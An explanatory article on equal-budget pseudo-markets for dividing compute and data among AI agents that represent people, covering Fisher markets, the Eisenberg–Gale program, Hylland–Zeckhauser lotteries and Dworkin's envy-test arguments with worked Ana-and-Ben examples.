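# Equal-budget pseudo-markets for allocating resources among AI agents that represent people

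## What is an equal-budget pseudo-market?

An equal-budget pseudo-market divides scarce resources among people without charging them money. An organiser gives every participant the same number of tokens, which buy nothing outside the market, and looks for prices at which the best choices participants can make with their tokens add up to exactly what is available. Economists developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2018) reports that the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania adopted a version to assign MBA students to courses. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each person the same amount of a virtual currency, which that person's AI agent would use to bid for computing power, proprietary datasets or high-priority slots for running tasks.

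### Tokens instead of money

Suppose Ana and Ben each have an AI agent, software that reports preferences, bids or negotiates for its user. This week, both agents are trying to get time on a computing cluster and access to a licensed dataset. There is one unit of each resource, and it can be divided. Half a unit of compute is half the cluster's hours, and half a unit of data is half the week's query allowance.

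Suppose the owner sells both for dollars. How much Ana will pay for an hour of compute depends on how useful the hour is to her and how much she will miss the dollars. The owner sees only her bid and cannot separate the two. If Ana is rich, her agent can outbid Ben's for hours she hardly needs.

An agent that spends tokens on compute gives up only the data those tokens could have bought. Ana's wealth has no effect, because nobody can bring dollars into the market or take tokens out of it. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) includes both features in its definition of an artificial-currency mechanism: the credits have no value outside it, and the organiser fixes the budgets before participants learn what the items are worth to them. Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, allow that people might exchange an agent currency for ordinary money. To the extent that people can do this,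 the budgets are equal only at the start.

Pseudo-markets for compute already exist, though not with equal budgets. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a system inside Google that divides several hundred thousand AI chips among its teams, using internal credits and prices that change about once a minute. Google deliberately gives teams unequal budgets of credits, based on business priority.

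### Prices that clear the market

The standard model is the Fisher market, which the economist Irving Fisher introduced in 1891 by way of a hydraulic analogy. Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria (2021), in *Matching Markets*, set it out as follows. Each participant $i$ has a budget $B_i$ of tokens. Each good $j$ comes in a fixed supply, here one unit, and has a price $p_j$ per unit. Participant $i$ receives an amount $x_{ij}$ of good $j$. In the linear version, $i$'s utility is

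$$u_i = \sum_j v_{ij}\, x_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the value of a unit of good $j$ to participant $i$.

A participant's *demand* at given prices is the best bundle that their budget covers, or the set of best bundles if several tie. With linear utilities, the participant spends every token on the good with the highest ratio of value to price. Prices and an allocation form a *competitive equilibrium* when everybody gets a bundle they demand and the market *clears*, meaning that only goods with a price of zero may be left over. If all the budgets are equal, the outcome is a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or CEEI.

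Suppose Ana's utility is 4 per unit of compute and 1 per unit of data. Ben's is 2 per unit of compute and 1 per unit of data. Each has a budget of 1 token.

If each good costs 1 token per unit, both agents spend everything on compute, so there is demand for two units of compute and none for data. Compute must become more expensive relative to data until one of them switches. Ben switches first, when compute costs twice as much as data, because he values a unit of compute twice as much as a unit of data. The two prices must also add up to 2 tokens, since the agents spend 2 tokens in total and buy one unit of each good. So compute costs 4/3 tokens and data costs 2/3.

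At those prices, Ana gets 3 units of utility per token from compute and 1.5 from data, so she spends her whole token on 3/4 of a unit of compute. Ben gets 1.5 per token from either good, so any mix is equally good for him. He buys the remaining 1/4 of the compute for 1/3 of a token and all the data for 2/3. Ana's utility is 3 and Ben's is 1.5.

### Why equal budgets rule out envy

An allocation is *envy-free* if no participant prefers another's bundle to their own. Equal budgets guarantee this. Suppose Ben preferred Ana's bundle. He has the same budget as Ana and faces the same prices, so he could have bought it too. But Ben received the best bundle he could afford, so he does not prefer hers. *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation* (2022) gives this argument in one sentence.

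In the example, Ana would get a value of 2 from Ben's bundle, compared with 3 from her own. Ben would get 1.5 from either bundle, because both goods give him the same value per token, so every bundle that costs one token is equally good to him.

The proof requires equal budgets, one set of prices for everyone, and freedom for anyone to buy any bundle, but it does not require linear utilities. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) extends the result to lotteries among people whose preferences do not fit the expected-utility model. However, suitable prices may not exist. Classical theorems guarantee an equilibrium for divisible goods when utilities are concave and never fall as a participant gets more, as Garg, Tao and Végh note in *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025). Indivisible goods, such as seats in a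 course, may have no equilibrium, so course allocation needs an approximate version.

An allocation can be free of envy and still be wasteful. If the organiser split everything equally, or threw everything away, nobody would envy anybody. The market's allocation is also *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other feasible allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The proof again uses prices. If a different division were better for Ana and no worse for Ben, Ana's new bundle would have to cost more than her budget, or she would have bought it already. Ben's would have to cost at least his whole budget, or he could have bought it and spent the leftover tokens on something more. Together, the new bundles would cost more tokens than there are in the market. But the entire supply costs exactly that many, so this division would require more than the supply.

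The step about Ben assumes that he always has a use for more. If each person can hold only one item, he may run out of uses for his tokens. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers this case by requiring participants to take the cheapest bundle when several are equally good.

Splitting each good in half would give Ana 2.5 and Ben 1.5. Under the market, Ana gets 3 and Ben still gets 1.5, so the whole gain from trade goes to Ana. Nobody can do worse than the equal split, because an equal share of everything costs exactly one budget and is always available to buy. Other divisions are also efficient and envy-free. Ana can have any share of the compute between 5/8 and 3/4, with Ben getting the rest and all the data. At 5/8, the gain goes to Ben instead (he gets 1.75 and she gets 2.5). The market gives Ana 3/4, the best share for her in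 that range, because Ben buys both goods and so his valuations set the goods' relative price.

If compute were the only good, the market would split it equally among participants, whatever they reported. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) makes this point about Fisher markets generally, and adds that identical participants also get equal shares. Equal tokens let Ben's agent express how much he wants compute compared with data, but not that he needs everything more badly than Ana does.

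### The Eisenberg–Gale program

Finding the prices by trial and error worked for two people and two goods. For linear Fisher markets of any size there is a better route, which Eisenberg and Gale published in 1959. Instead of searching for prices, solve one optimisation problem over allocations:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_i B_i \log u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1 \;\text{ for every good } j.$$

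No prices appear in the problem, but they come out of its solution. Each supply constraint has a multiplier, which measures how fast the objective would rise if there were slightly more of that good, and these multipliers are the equilibrium prices. The link is in the optimality conditions, which Xu and colleagues state as

$$\frac{v_{ij}}{p_j} \le \frac{u_i}{B_i} \quad \text{for all } i, j, \quad \text{with equality wherever } x_{ij} > 0.$$

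The right-hand side is participant $i$'s overall utility per token. So the condition amounts to the earlier rule that nobody spends tokens on a good that gives them less utility per token than another. Xu and colleagues also state a theorem that equilibrium prices and utilities are unique in this setting, although several allocations may produce them.

We can check the example by giving Ana a share $x$ of the compute and Ben the rest plus the data. Ana's utility is then $4x$ and Ben's is $2(1-x) + 1 = 3 - 2x$. With budgets of 1, we maximise $\log(4x) + \log(3-2x)$, which gives $1/x = 2/(3-2x)$, so $x = 3/4$. The price of compute is Ana's value for it, 4, divided by her utility per token, 3, which gives 4/3 as expected.

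With equal budgets, maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of utilities, known as the Nash product. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, give this as one reason why CEEI is an especially appealing rule when utilities are additive. A planner could instead maximise the sum of utilities, which would mean giving Ana all the compute, for a total of 5. Maximising the lower of the two utilities would mean splitting the compute evenly and giving Ben all the data, so that both have a utility of 2, but Ana would then envy Ben. Maximising the product gives a result between these two, and *Stochastic Online Fisher Markets* (2022) describes it in general as a compromise between the two objectives.

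Another advantage of the product is that an AI agent gains nothing for its user by multiplying all its reported values by the same number. Multiplying all of Ben's values by 10 doesn't change his preferences between bundles. It changes the product only by a constant factor, so the allocation stays the same, whereas a planner who adds up utilities would now give him everything. Because values can be rescaled this way, Ana's 3 and Ben's 1.5 have no common scale. They don't mean that she is twice as well off, and the envy test doesn't compare them.

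### What unequal budgets change

If Ana has 2 tokens and Ben has 1, and their preferences stay the same, prices must add up to 3, and the market clears with compute at 2 and data at 1. Ana buys all the compute, Ben buys all the data, and their utilities are 4 and 1. Ben would get 2 from Ana's bundle, so he envies her. Only one step of the proof that equal budgets prevent envy fails here. That step requires that Ben can afford Ana's bundle, but it costs 2 tokens and he has 1. If Ana has 10 tokens and Ben still has 1, she buys all the compute and more than half of the data.

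| Tokens (Ana, Ben) | Price of compute, data | Ana gets | Ben gets | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Ana's bundle, valued by Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4/3, 2/3 | 3/4 of compute | 1/4 of compute, all data | 3, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1 | 2, 1 | all compute | all data | 4, 1 | 2 |
| 10, 1 | 8.8, 2.2 | all compute, 6/11 of data | 5/11 of data | 4.55, 0.45 | 2.55 |

All three outcomes are Pareto efficient, because the proof of efficiency doesn't require equal budgets. In the Eisenberg–Gale program, the budgets are the weights on each person's log utility. The organiser can pick any weights and still get an efficient allocation, so the case for equal budgets has to rest on fairness.

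### Where the idea comes from

Duncan Foley proposed the no-envy test in 1967, in an essay on resource allocation and the public sector. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, adopted it as the definition of equity and called an allocation "fair" only if it was both equitable and efficient. Othman and colleagues cite both economists for CEEI, which gives participants equal amounts of what they call "funny money". As in the Ana and Ben example, an allocation can be efficient and free of envy between individuals without being the equal-budget outcome. Braverman and colleagues credit Varian with showing that the equal-budget outcome does follow if groups of participants must also be free of envy.

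Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, extended the approach to problems in which each person gets one position. Participants spend their tokens on probabilities of getting each one. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended an ideal of equality of resources. This ideal relies heavily on Foley's and Varian's conception of envy-free allocation, according to an *Editors' Note* introducing Varian's later assessment of it. Tomašev and colleagues adapt Dworkin's version, an auction among people with equal purchasing power, for AI agents.

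## Why would equal budgets be fair?

Ronald Dworkin made the best-known moral case for equal budgets in 1981, in "What Is Equality? Part 2".

### The island auction

Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors with no hope of early rescue dividing up an uninhabited island that has plenty of resources.

1. The survivors agree that nobody has a prior claim to anything. They choose an auctioneer, who gives each of them the same large number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake.
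2. The auctioneer lists every separate item as a lot. Anyone may ask to bid for part of an item, such as one corner of a field, and that part then becomes a lot of its own.
3. The auctioneer announces a price for each lot. If several people want a lot at its price, or nobody does, the auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer.
4. Even then, the survivors may change their bids or ask for different lots, which starts another round.
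5. The auction ends when everyone is content. The result passes what Dworkin calls the *envy test*: no survivor would rather have someone else's purchases than their own.

An equal split of goods passes the envy test but can still be unfair. In Dworkin's example, an auctioneer trades everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then gives each survivor an identical portion. Nobody envies anybody, but a survivor who hates both has a good complaint. In the auction, that survivor's bids would have helped determine what the island's goods were worth.

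The auction also measures the size of each person's share. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* says that the value of what one person holds should reflect its opportunity cost, meaning the cost of denying it to others. The more the others want a field, the more clamshells its buyer must pay. Prices can measure shares this way only if budgets are equal, since a rich bidder would push up the price of whatever he liked, and everyone else would have to pay more because of his wealth.

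Dworkin wanted shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", terms that a review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) explains. People may justly end up with more because they save, live cheaply or choose more profitable work, but not because they were luckier in their natural abilities. Equal clamshells achieve the first aim but only part of the second. A blind survivor gets as many as a sighted one, and once farming and trade begin, the talented will become richer and the others may envy them. Dworkin's remedy is a hypothetical insurance market, which sets compensation for disability and lack of talent.

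### Equal shares of particular goods

Unlike Dworkin's auction, which covers everything on the island, a market for compute and data covers only a few goods in a society where incomes stay unequal. Defending equal budgets therefore requires a reason to equalise those goods and leave the rest alone. The economist James Tobin offered one in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970), where he gave the name *specific egalitarianism* to the view that certain scarce goods should be distributed less unequally than the ability to pay for them. Many people who accept unequal spending on cars and boats object to unequal access to food, medical care or votes.

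Tobin wanted both cash transfers to the poor that left market prices alone and equal distribution of essentials outside the market, according to Dimand's (2003) *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, whose title repeats Tobin's.

Tobin argued that for some goods a ban on selling is essential, though most economists would ask why a person who prefers cash to a ration shouldn't be free to sell it. Buying and selling votes can be proved to benefit both sides, but we still forbid it because wealth isn't meant to count in voting. The case for treating compute like votes and medical care is stronger if access to AI comes to determine who wins in court or gets a diagnosis, and weaker if most compute is used for entertainment.

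Unlike Tobin's rations, a token market lets people choose among the goods on the list. Identical rations work well when everybody needs roughly the same amount and incomes are very unequal, while prices do better when needs vary widely and incomes are similar. Equal token budgets create similar incomes artificially, so the choice between rations and prices depends mainly on how much needs vary, and needs for compute vary enormously.

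### Agent currency in place of clamshells

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapt Dworkin's auction to address conflicts between AI agents. An agent can serve its own user faithfully and still have no guidance on what to do when other, equally faithful agents compete for the same resource. The proposed auction covers a shared pool of resources that agents draw on, not the agents themselves. Besides compute, datasets and priority slots, the pool might include specialised tools and model components. Each user has an equal share of the currency, which their agent can bid only with their permission, and high bids might need further approval.

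Their envy test requires that no user prefer another user's bundle and unspent currency to their own. In a closed market that runs once, unspent currency is worthless, so counting it makes no difference. Counting it matters if the currency keeps its value into the next round.

They also offer an alternative, much weaker guarantee that applies the test to the agents' preferences instead of the users'. Take Ben from the earlier example, whose agent reported that he values a unit of compute at 2 and a unit of data at 1, and bought him a quarter of the compute and all the data. If Ben really values a unit of compute at 6, he would get 2.5 from his own bundle and 4.5 from Ana's. He would envy Ana, even though his bundle passes the test under the values his agent reported.

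The proposal is a sketch that includes no mechanism for finding prices and no experiment. Tomašev and colleagues concede several problems. More capable agents may bid better or get more out of the same resources, which would bring back the unfair advantage that equal currency was meant to remove. Ideas of fairness differ between cultures. Some agents will act for groups or organisations, so a fair division among agents may not be a fair division among people.

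They also concede that the auction counts only the preferences of those who take part. People who have no AI agent, or don't want one bidding for them, would need an additional mechanism. If the envy test only compares participants with each other, a market that left out half the population could still pass it.

An organiser could easily close part of the gap by giving absent people a budget and a standing order to buy an equal share of every good, since one budget always covers that share. They wouldn't need to state any preferences. However, a hundredth of a cluster is useless to someone who can't run anything on it, and a ban on resale stops them from exchanging it for something else.

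Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, proposes a remedy that reaches such people more directly. (His tokens are the snippets of text by which providers meter the use of a language model, so they have value in themselves, unlike the tokens of a pseudo-market.) The US Treasury would buy AI services in bulk, and every American would get a monthly allocation to spend with any certified provider. Frazier's example is a taqueria owner whose landlord and insurer use AI against her, while she has a free chatbot that cuts out after five exchanges. His proposal is close to Tobin's approach, since it would guarantee everyone a minimum of one essential good, but rich users could still buy as much as they liked above that minimum.

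### Expensive tastes

Suppose 100 participants share a cluster with 900 hours of compute and a dataset with an allowance of 900 queries. Ninety of them want only compute, and ten want only data. Each participant has one token to spend. An hour of compute then costs 1/10 of a token, so each compute user gets 10 hours. A query costs 1/90 of a token, so each data user gets 90 queries. The allocation is efficient and nobody envies anybody else. But if an hour and a query are equally beneficial, each data user benefits nine times as much as each compute user.

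Philosophers would say that the compute users have an *expensive taste*, meaning that they need more resources than other people to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Someone who believes in equality of welfare would compensate them. Arneson quotes Dworkin's definition of that ideal in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*, under which transfers continue until no further transfer would make people's welfare more equal.

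Dworkin rejected equality of welfare, using the example of Louis, who teaches himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs. If Louis gets extra money to restore his welfare to everyone else's level, others have less because of a project he chose. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) agrees that Louis should get nothing extra, but only because he chose his taste. Cohen compares Paul, who loves photography, which is expensive, with Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul passes the envy test because he can afford to fish as easily as Fred can, but he hates fishing and could not have helped hating it, so Cohen would subsidise his photography. In deciding who should be compensated, Cohen distinguishes choice from bad luck, while Dworkin distinguishes people's preferences from their resources.

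Under Richard Arneson's theory, equality of opportunity for welfare, Louis would also get no help and Paul would. Cohen disagrees with Arneson about the case of Jude, who needed very little to be happy until he read Hemingway and wanted to watch bullfights. Even with the new taste, Jude needs less money than most people to be as happy as they are. Under Arneson's principle he would stay poor, since he could have remained content with less. Under Dworkin's he would get a full equal share. Cohen would pay for the trip to Spain but still let Jude have somewhat less than others, because Cohen thinks that both resources and welfare count.

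Dworkin allowed compensation for cravings that a person wishes they didn't have. Cohen replies that this doesn't cover the typical case, such as a music lover who regrets that the music they love is expensive but doesn't regret loving it.

Dworkin had two further replies. First, Paul values photography and would probably not say that loving it makes his life worse than Fred's, so it is odd for him to demand compensation for it. Second, hardly anyone chooses the convictions behind their tastes, so a theory that compensates people for all unchosen tastes turns back into equality of welfare. Cohen later moved in that direction himself. *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009) describes his revised view that society should compensate people even for a chosen taste if it rests on a judgment about what is valuable, because it would be unreasonable to expect them not to develop it.

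On the principle, Cohen seems to need only the fact that whether a taste is expensive depends on who else is in the market. A token market makes this easy to see. With ninety data users and ten compute users, compute would have been the cheap taste, and no one in the example is responsible for how many users want each resource.

This doesn't mean the organiser should give compute users more tokens. If each compute user got two, the price of compute would double and each would still get 10 hours, because the ten data users weren't buying any compute. Extra tokens would help where the two groups do compete, but then every AI agent would have a reason to claim that its user has the expensive taste, even if that were false. It is less clear whether people would actually develop expensive tastes to collect compensation. *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (Kaplow, 2006) points out that choosing such a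 taste seems irrational to begin with.

A different mix of queries and hours would help the compute users. If the owner can exchange queries for hours one for one, there are 1,800 units to share, both goods have the same price, and everyone gets 18 units of whichever they want. So a good part of the inequality came from the owner's decision to stock equal amounts of two goods that people did not want equally.

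### Need, talent and welfare

Equal budgets ignore how badly people need things, even when someone's life depends on the result, because multiplying all of a person's values by the same number doesn't change what their agent buys. Tomašev and colleagues expect bids to reflect the strength of users' demand and to send resources to their highest-value uses. That is true only if "value" means willingness to give up other goods in the same market. The best defence of equal budgets is that the alternative requires someone to compare different people's needs, and an agent can exaggerate its user's needs without giving anything up. This defence is much weaker when there is independent evidence of need, such as a medical record.

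Cohen makes the problem harder for Dworkin with the case of a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. The man lacks no ability, so a theory that compensates only for missing resources has trouble explaining why he should get the medicine. The obvious reason is his pain, which is a fact about his welfare.

The economist John Roemer made a related argument in 1986. Suppose two people enjoy the same goods to different degrees because their bodies produce different amounts of endorphins. Endorphins then look like one more resource, and someone who wants to equalise resources should compensate the person with fewer. Roemer proved that an allocation rule must equalise welfare if it treats hidden resources of this kind consistently with ordinary ones and meets a few other conditions. A defender of Dworkin can refuse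 to count endorphins as a resource, since describing every taste as a shortage of some inner ingredient assumes away the distinction between a person and their circumstances. That description seems fair for pain but forced for a love of photography.

Varian (1985), in *Dworkin on Equality of Resources*, remarks that economists had studied this question before Dworkin but rarely explained their results to philosophers. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed in 1974 that when people differ in talent and have to work for what they consume, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free. Efficiency may require a skilled person to work long hours, and the pay that stops her envying the idle may be enough to make the unskilled envy her. Varian responded the same year by changing the comparison, so that anyone who envies a surgeon's income must also imagine producing what the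 surgeon produces. A token market with a fixed pool of resources avoids the problem, as long as the organiser compares only what participants receive and not what they make with it.

### Does fairness require a market?

The philosopher Joseph Heath argued in "Dworkin's Auction" (2004) that Dworkin had misunderstood his own auction. Heath sees no conceptual connection between the envy test and the auction. He adds that the auction produces its results only under highly idealised conditions, so it can't support Dworkin's presumption in favour of real-life markets.

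Heath is right that a division can pass the test without any market. Ana and Ben had a range of efficient, envy-free divisions, and the equal-budget market produces only one of them. But the range shrinks as the population grows. Paul Champsaur and Guy Laroque showed in 1981 that in a very large economy where tastes vary gradually from person to person, efficient and envy-free allocations are equal-budget market outcomes. The intuition is that two people with nearly the same tastes can't have noticeably different budgets without one envying the other. If a chain of people, each with tastes close to the next person's, connects everybody, all the budgets must be equal.

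His second complaint is a stronger objection to Dworkin than to a token market. An organiser can fix the supply, issue equal budgets and announce one price per good, whereas no government can do this for a whole economy. But a token market still relies on the idealised assumption that participants know what they want and what the goods will do for them.

### What goes into the auction, and in what lots

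Before anyone can bid, someone has to decide what to auction and how to divide it into lots. The division matters even when the pool is fixed. If the owner sold compute and data only as a package, Ana and Ben would each end up with half of both, and Ana would get 2.5 instead of 3. Selling cluster time only in blocks of 100 hours would shut out people who need ten, and selling it in scattered minutes would make it useless for a long training run. In 1987, Dworkin developed the answer that resources should be offered in as flexible a form as possible, so that lots can fit many different plans. In the example with 100 participants, this means auctioning the owner's purchasing money before it is spent on hours and queries. This is a good principle, but each extra lot gives participants more to evaluate.

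Dworkin refused to auction people's labour, because the talented would have to pay a high price for their own free time, and he thought this would enslave them. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) argues that this refusal leaves an inequality between talented and untalented people that egalitarians can't justify. Jarrett argues in *Dworkin’s Equality of Resources Beyond Private Property* that equal concern for everyone fits common ownership better than equal private holdings. A market in hours of use could operate under either system, since bidders don't acquire the cluster itself.

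For AI agents, resources held outside the market matter at least as much. If Ana owns a private cluster and Ben owns nothing, equal tokens give them equal claims on the shared pool, but she still has far more computing power overall. An organiser could count private holdings against people's budgets, but would then have to inspect those holdings, and the budgets would no longer be equal. A more modest defence is that equal budgets are only meant to keep the shared pool from adding to the inequality that already exists. Even this can fail if Ana's own hardware lets her get more out of the shared data than Ben can.

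### What "aggregating preferences fairly" can mean

Tomašev and colleagues present auctions as a way to align AI agents with the preferences of many people at once. In one sense, the market aggregates those preferences. Everyone's reports help set the prices, and everyone has the same purchasing power, so nobody's trade-offs count for more because of their wealth.

An equal-budget market can divide a cluster's hours between Ana and Ben, but it doesn't produce a collective judgment about whether the cluster should exist, or whether either of them should be allowed to use it for surveillance. Questions like these need a vote, a rule or a regulator. In the standard model, people care only about their own bundles. If Ben objects to what Ana does with her hours, his objection affects the allocation only if he spends his own tokens to keep the hours from her.

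The market also has no test for whether a preference deserves to be satisfied. Cohen takes from John Rawls the point that pleasure in discriminating against others should carry no weight in working out what justice requires, but a token spent on that pleasure buys as much compute as any other.

Finally, the market doesn't maximize total welfare. Tomašev and colleagues mention the "price of fairness", which is how far a fair division's total welfare falls below the highest attainable total. The size of this loss depends on the units used to measure each person's utility. For Ana and Ben, the highest total was 5 and the market's total was 4.5, a loss of a tenth. If we measure Ben's utility in units ten times smaller, the highest total becomes 30 and the market's becomes 18, a loss of two-fifths, although neither person's preferences have changed.

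## How can one item per person be shared out by lottery?

So far, Ana and Ben could split each resource. Suppose instead that Ana, Ben and a third participant, Cara, each have one job to run tonight, and each job needs a whole slot on the cluster. There are three slots, starting now (A), at midnight (B) and at dawn (C). Because budgets are equal, either everyone can afford slot A at a given token price or nobody can. Hylland and Zeckhauser avoid this by selling chances of getting a slot. They became interested in the problem partly because Harvard needed a way to assign freshmen to residential houses.

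All three participants rank slot A over B over C. Ana and Ben have deadlines and value the slots at 1, 0.2 and 0. Cara values them at 1, 0.8 and 0. These values represent which gambles each person would accept. Cara's 0.8 means she is indifferent between getting B for certain and an 80% chance of A with a 20% chance of C.

### The Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism

1. Each participant, or their AI agent, reports a utility for every item.
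2. The organiser treats each item as one unit of probability and gives everyone a budget of one token. If A costs 2 tokens, a 40% chance of A costs 0.8.
3. For any list of prices, the organiser works out each participant's best lottery. It can cost at most one token, and its probabilities must add up to one. If several lotteries are equally good, the participant gets the cheapest.
4. The organiser looks for prices at which the demand for each item adds up to exactly one unit.
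5. A single draw for the whole group turns the probabilities into an assignment.

In symbols, participant $i$ chooses probabilities $x_{ij}$ to maximise $\sum_j u_{ij}x_{ij}$ subject to $\sum_j x_{ij} = 1$ and $\sum_j p_j x_{ij} \le 1$. Prices are in equilibrium when $\sum_i x_{ij} = 1$ for every item $j$.

Suppose A costs 2 tokens, B costs 1 and C is free. Ana spends her token on a one-half chance of A and takes C for the remaining one-half chance, which gives her an expected utility of 0.5. Getting B for certain would give her only 0.2. Ben is in the same position. Cara would also get 0.5 from that lottery, but B gives her 0.8, so she spends her token on B. Total demand is one unit of each slot, so these are equilibrium prices.

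The simplest alternative is *random priority*, in which the organiser draws a random order and people pick in turn. Since all three people rank the slots in the same order, each has a one-third chance of each slot. Ana and Ben then get 0.4 on average and Cara gets 0.6, so all three would prefer the market's lotteries.

### From probabilities to an assignment

The organiser can't run a separate lottery for each person, because Ana and Ben would both win A a quarter of the time. Here, the organiser can instead toss a coin to decide which of them gets A and which gets C, and give B to Cara. For larger groups, it isn't obvious that a suitable draw exists.

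The organiser can write each person's probability of getting each item in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each item. If every row and every column adds up to one, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that the table is a weighted average of complete assignments. The organiser can then draw one of those assignments, using the weights as probabilities, and each person will get each item with the probability in the table. Garrett Birkhoff proved the theorem in 1946, and John von Neumann gave another proof in 1953. Hylland and Zeckhauser devised their own procedure before learning of both results from comments on a draft.

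Their procedure removes fractions from the table a few at a time. Suppose part of a table looks like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Cara | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The organiser can move 0.125 of Ana's probability from B to A and the same amount of Cara's from A to B. This leaves every row and column total unchanged and reduces Ana's chance of B to zero. The organiser can instead move 0.375 in the opposite direction, which reduces Ana's chance of A to zero. The organiser picks the first move with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4, so that each person's chances stay the same on average. Each step eliminates at least one fraction, and the process ends when only zeros and ones are left.

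### More than one equilibrium

The same reports from Ana, Ben and Cara also support a second equilibrium, in which A costs 2.5 tokens, B costs 0.5 and C is free. At these prices, Ana and Ben get equal value per token from A and B. Cara would have half a token left over if she bought B outright, so she instead buys a 75% chance of B and a 25% chance of A.

| | Prices of A, B, C | Ana and Ben each get | Cara gets | Utilities (Ana, Ben, Cara) |
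|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | none | 1/3 of each | 1/3 of each | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 |
| First equilibrium | 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 A, 1/2 C | B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Second equilibrium | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 3/8 A, 1/8 B, 1/2 C | 1/4 A, 3/4 B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.85 |

Both equilibria are efficient and free of envy, but Cara prefers the second while Ana and Ben prefer the first. In the second, Ana and Ben do no better than under random priority. They can't do worse, because they can always afford a third of each slot.

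Equal budgets therefore don't settle who gets the gains from trade. That may depend on a detail of the software that finds the prices. Hylland and Zeckhauser suggest adding randomness to the algorithm so that nobody can predict which equilibrium it will reach. This makes the choice of equilibrium harder to exploit, but an organiser who cares which one is chosen would need a published rule for choosing it.

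Vazirani and Yannakakis (2020) show in *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* that multiplying every price's distance from 1 by the same positive factor leaves the lotteries unchanged. For example, prices of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 would give the same lotteries as 2, 1 and 0. By convention, prices are scaled so that the cheapest item is free.

### Why equilibrium prices exist

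The Eisenberg–Gale program is a convex optimisation problem, and the solutions of such a problem always form a connected set. But no other equilibria lie between the two above. Vazirani and Yannakakis use a four-person market with disconnected equilibria to rule out a convex program for this mechanism.

Raising the price of whatever is in excess demand may not work either. At the second set of prices, Cara buys a 75% chance of B. If B's price rises from 0.5 to 0.75, she has fewer tokens left for upgrading to A, so she buys a larger chance of B, about 86%. Economists call B a Giffen good in this case. Hylland and Zeckhauser warn that such goods are likely because probabilities must add up to one.

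Their proof that equilibrium prices exist uses a fixed-point theorem. A fixed point of a rule is an input that the rule leaves unchanged. For a suitable rule that adjusts prices in response to excess demand, a fixed point is a list of prices at which supply and demand match. Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point under certain conditions, even when the rule allows several outputs for the same input. The rule must allow this here because people may be indifferent between lotteries.

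One condition is that demand doesn't jump when prices change slightly. If A costs slightly more than one token and B costs less than one by an even smaller amount, Ana can afford almost no chance of A. If both cost exactly one token, she can buy A for certain. Restricting the search to prices at which at least one item is free removes the jump, because she can fill the rest of her lottery with the free item. The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find the prices. *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Liu, Tao and Yan, 2026) proves that computing an exact equilibrium is among the hardest problems of its kind.

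The proof also depends on handing out tokens. If people instead start with equal shares of each item and trade them, there may be no prices that clear the market. Hylland and Zeckhauser give an example with one place in position A and two in position B. Two people prefer A and the third prefers B. Each starts with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. If A costs more than B, the two who want A can't afford to exchange any of their B for it, so nobody buys the third person's share of A. If A costs no more than B, they both want the single place in A for certain. With equal tokens, a price of 2 for A and 0 for B clears the market.

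### Why participants must take the cheapest lottery

Suppose there are only two slots, A and B. Ana doesn't mind which she gets, but Ben prefers A. If A costs 2 tokens and B is free, Ben buys a half chance of each. Ana might do the same, since every lottery is equally good for her, and then the market clears. This is wasteful, because Ben could have had A for certain without making Ana worse off.

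The rule in step 3 prevents this by making Ana take B, which is free. Half of A is then unsold, so A's price must fall until Ben can afford all of A.

With this rule, the earlier proof of efficiency works again, because no lottery that a participant likes as much as their own can be cheaper. For most participants, this is true even without the rule. If an equally good lottery were cheaper, they could use the savings to buy a slightly higher chance of getting their favourite item, which would make them better off. The rule affects only participants who are already certain to get a favourite item, because they have no use for the savings.

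### Random priority and probabilistic serial

Like random priority, *probabilistic serial*, which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin introduced in 2001, needs only people's rankings. Imagine that each item is a cake, and the share of it that a person eats is their chance of getting that item. Everyone eats at the same speed from their favourite cake, moves to the next one left on their list when it runs out, and stops after eating the equivalent of one whole cake.

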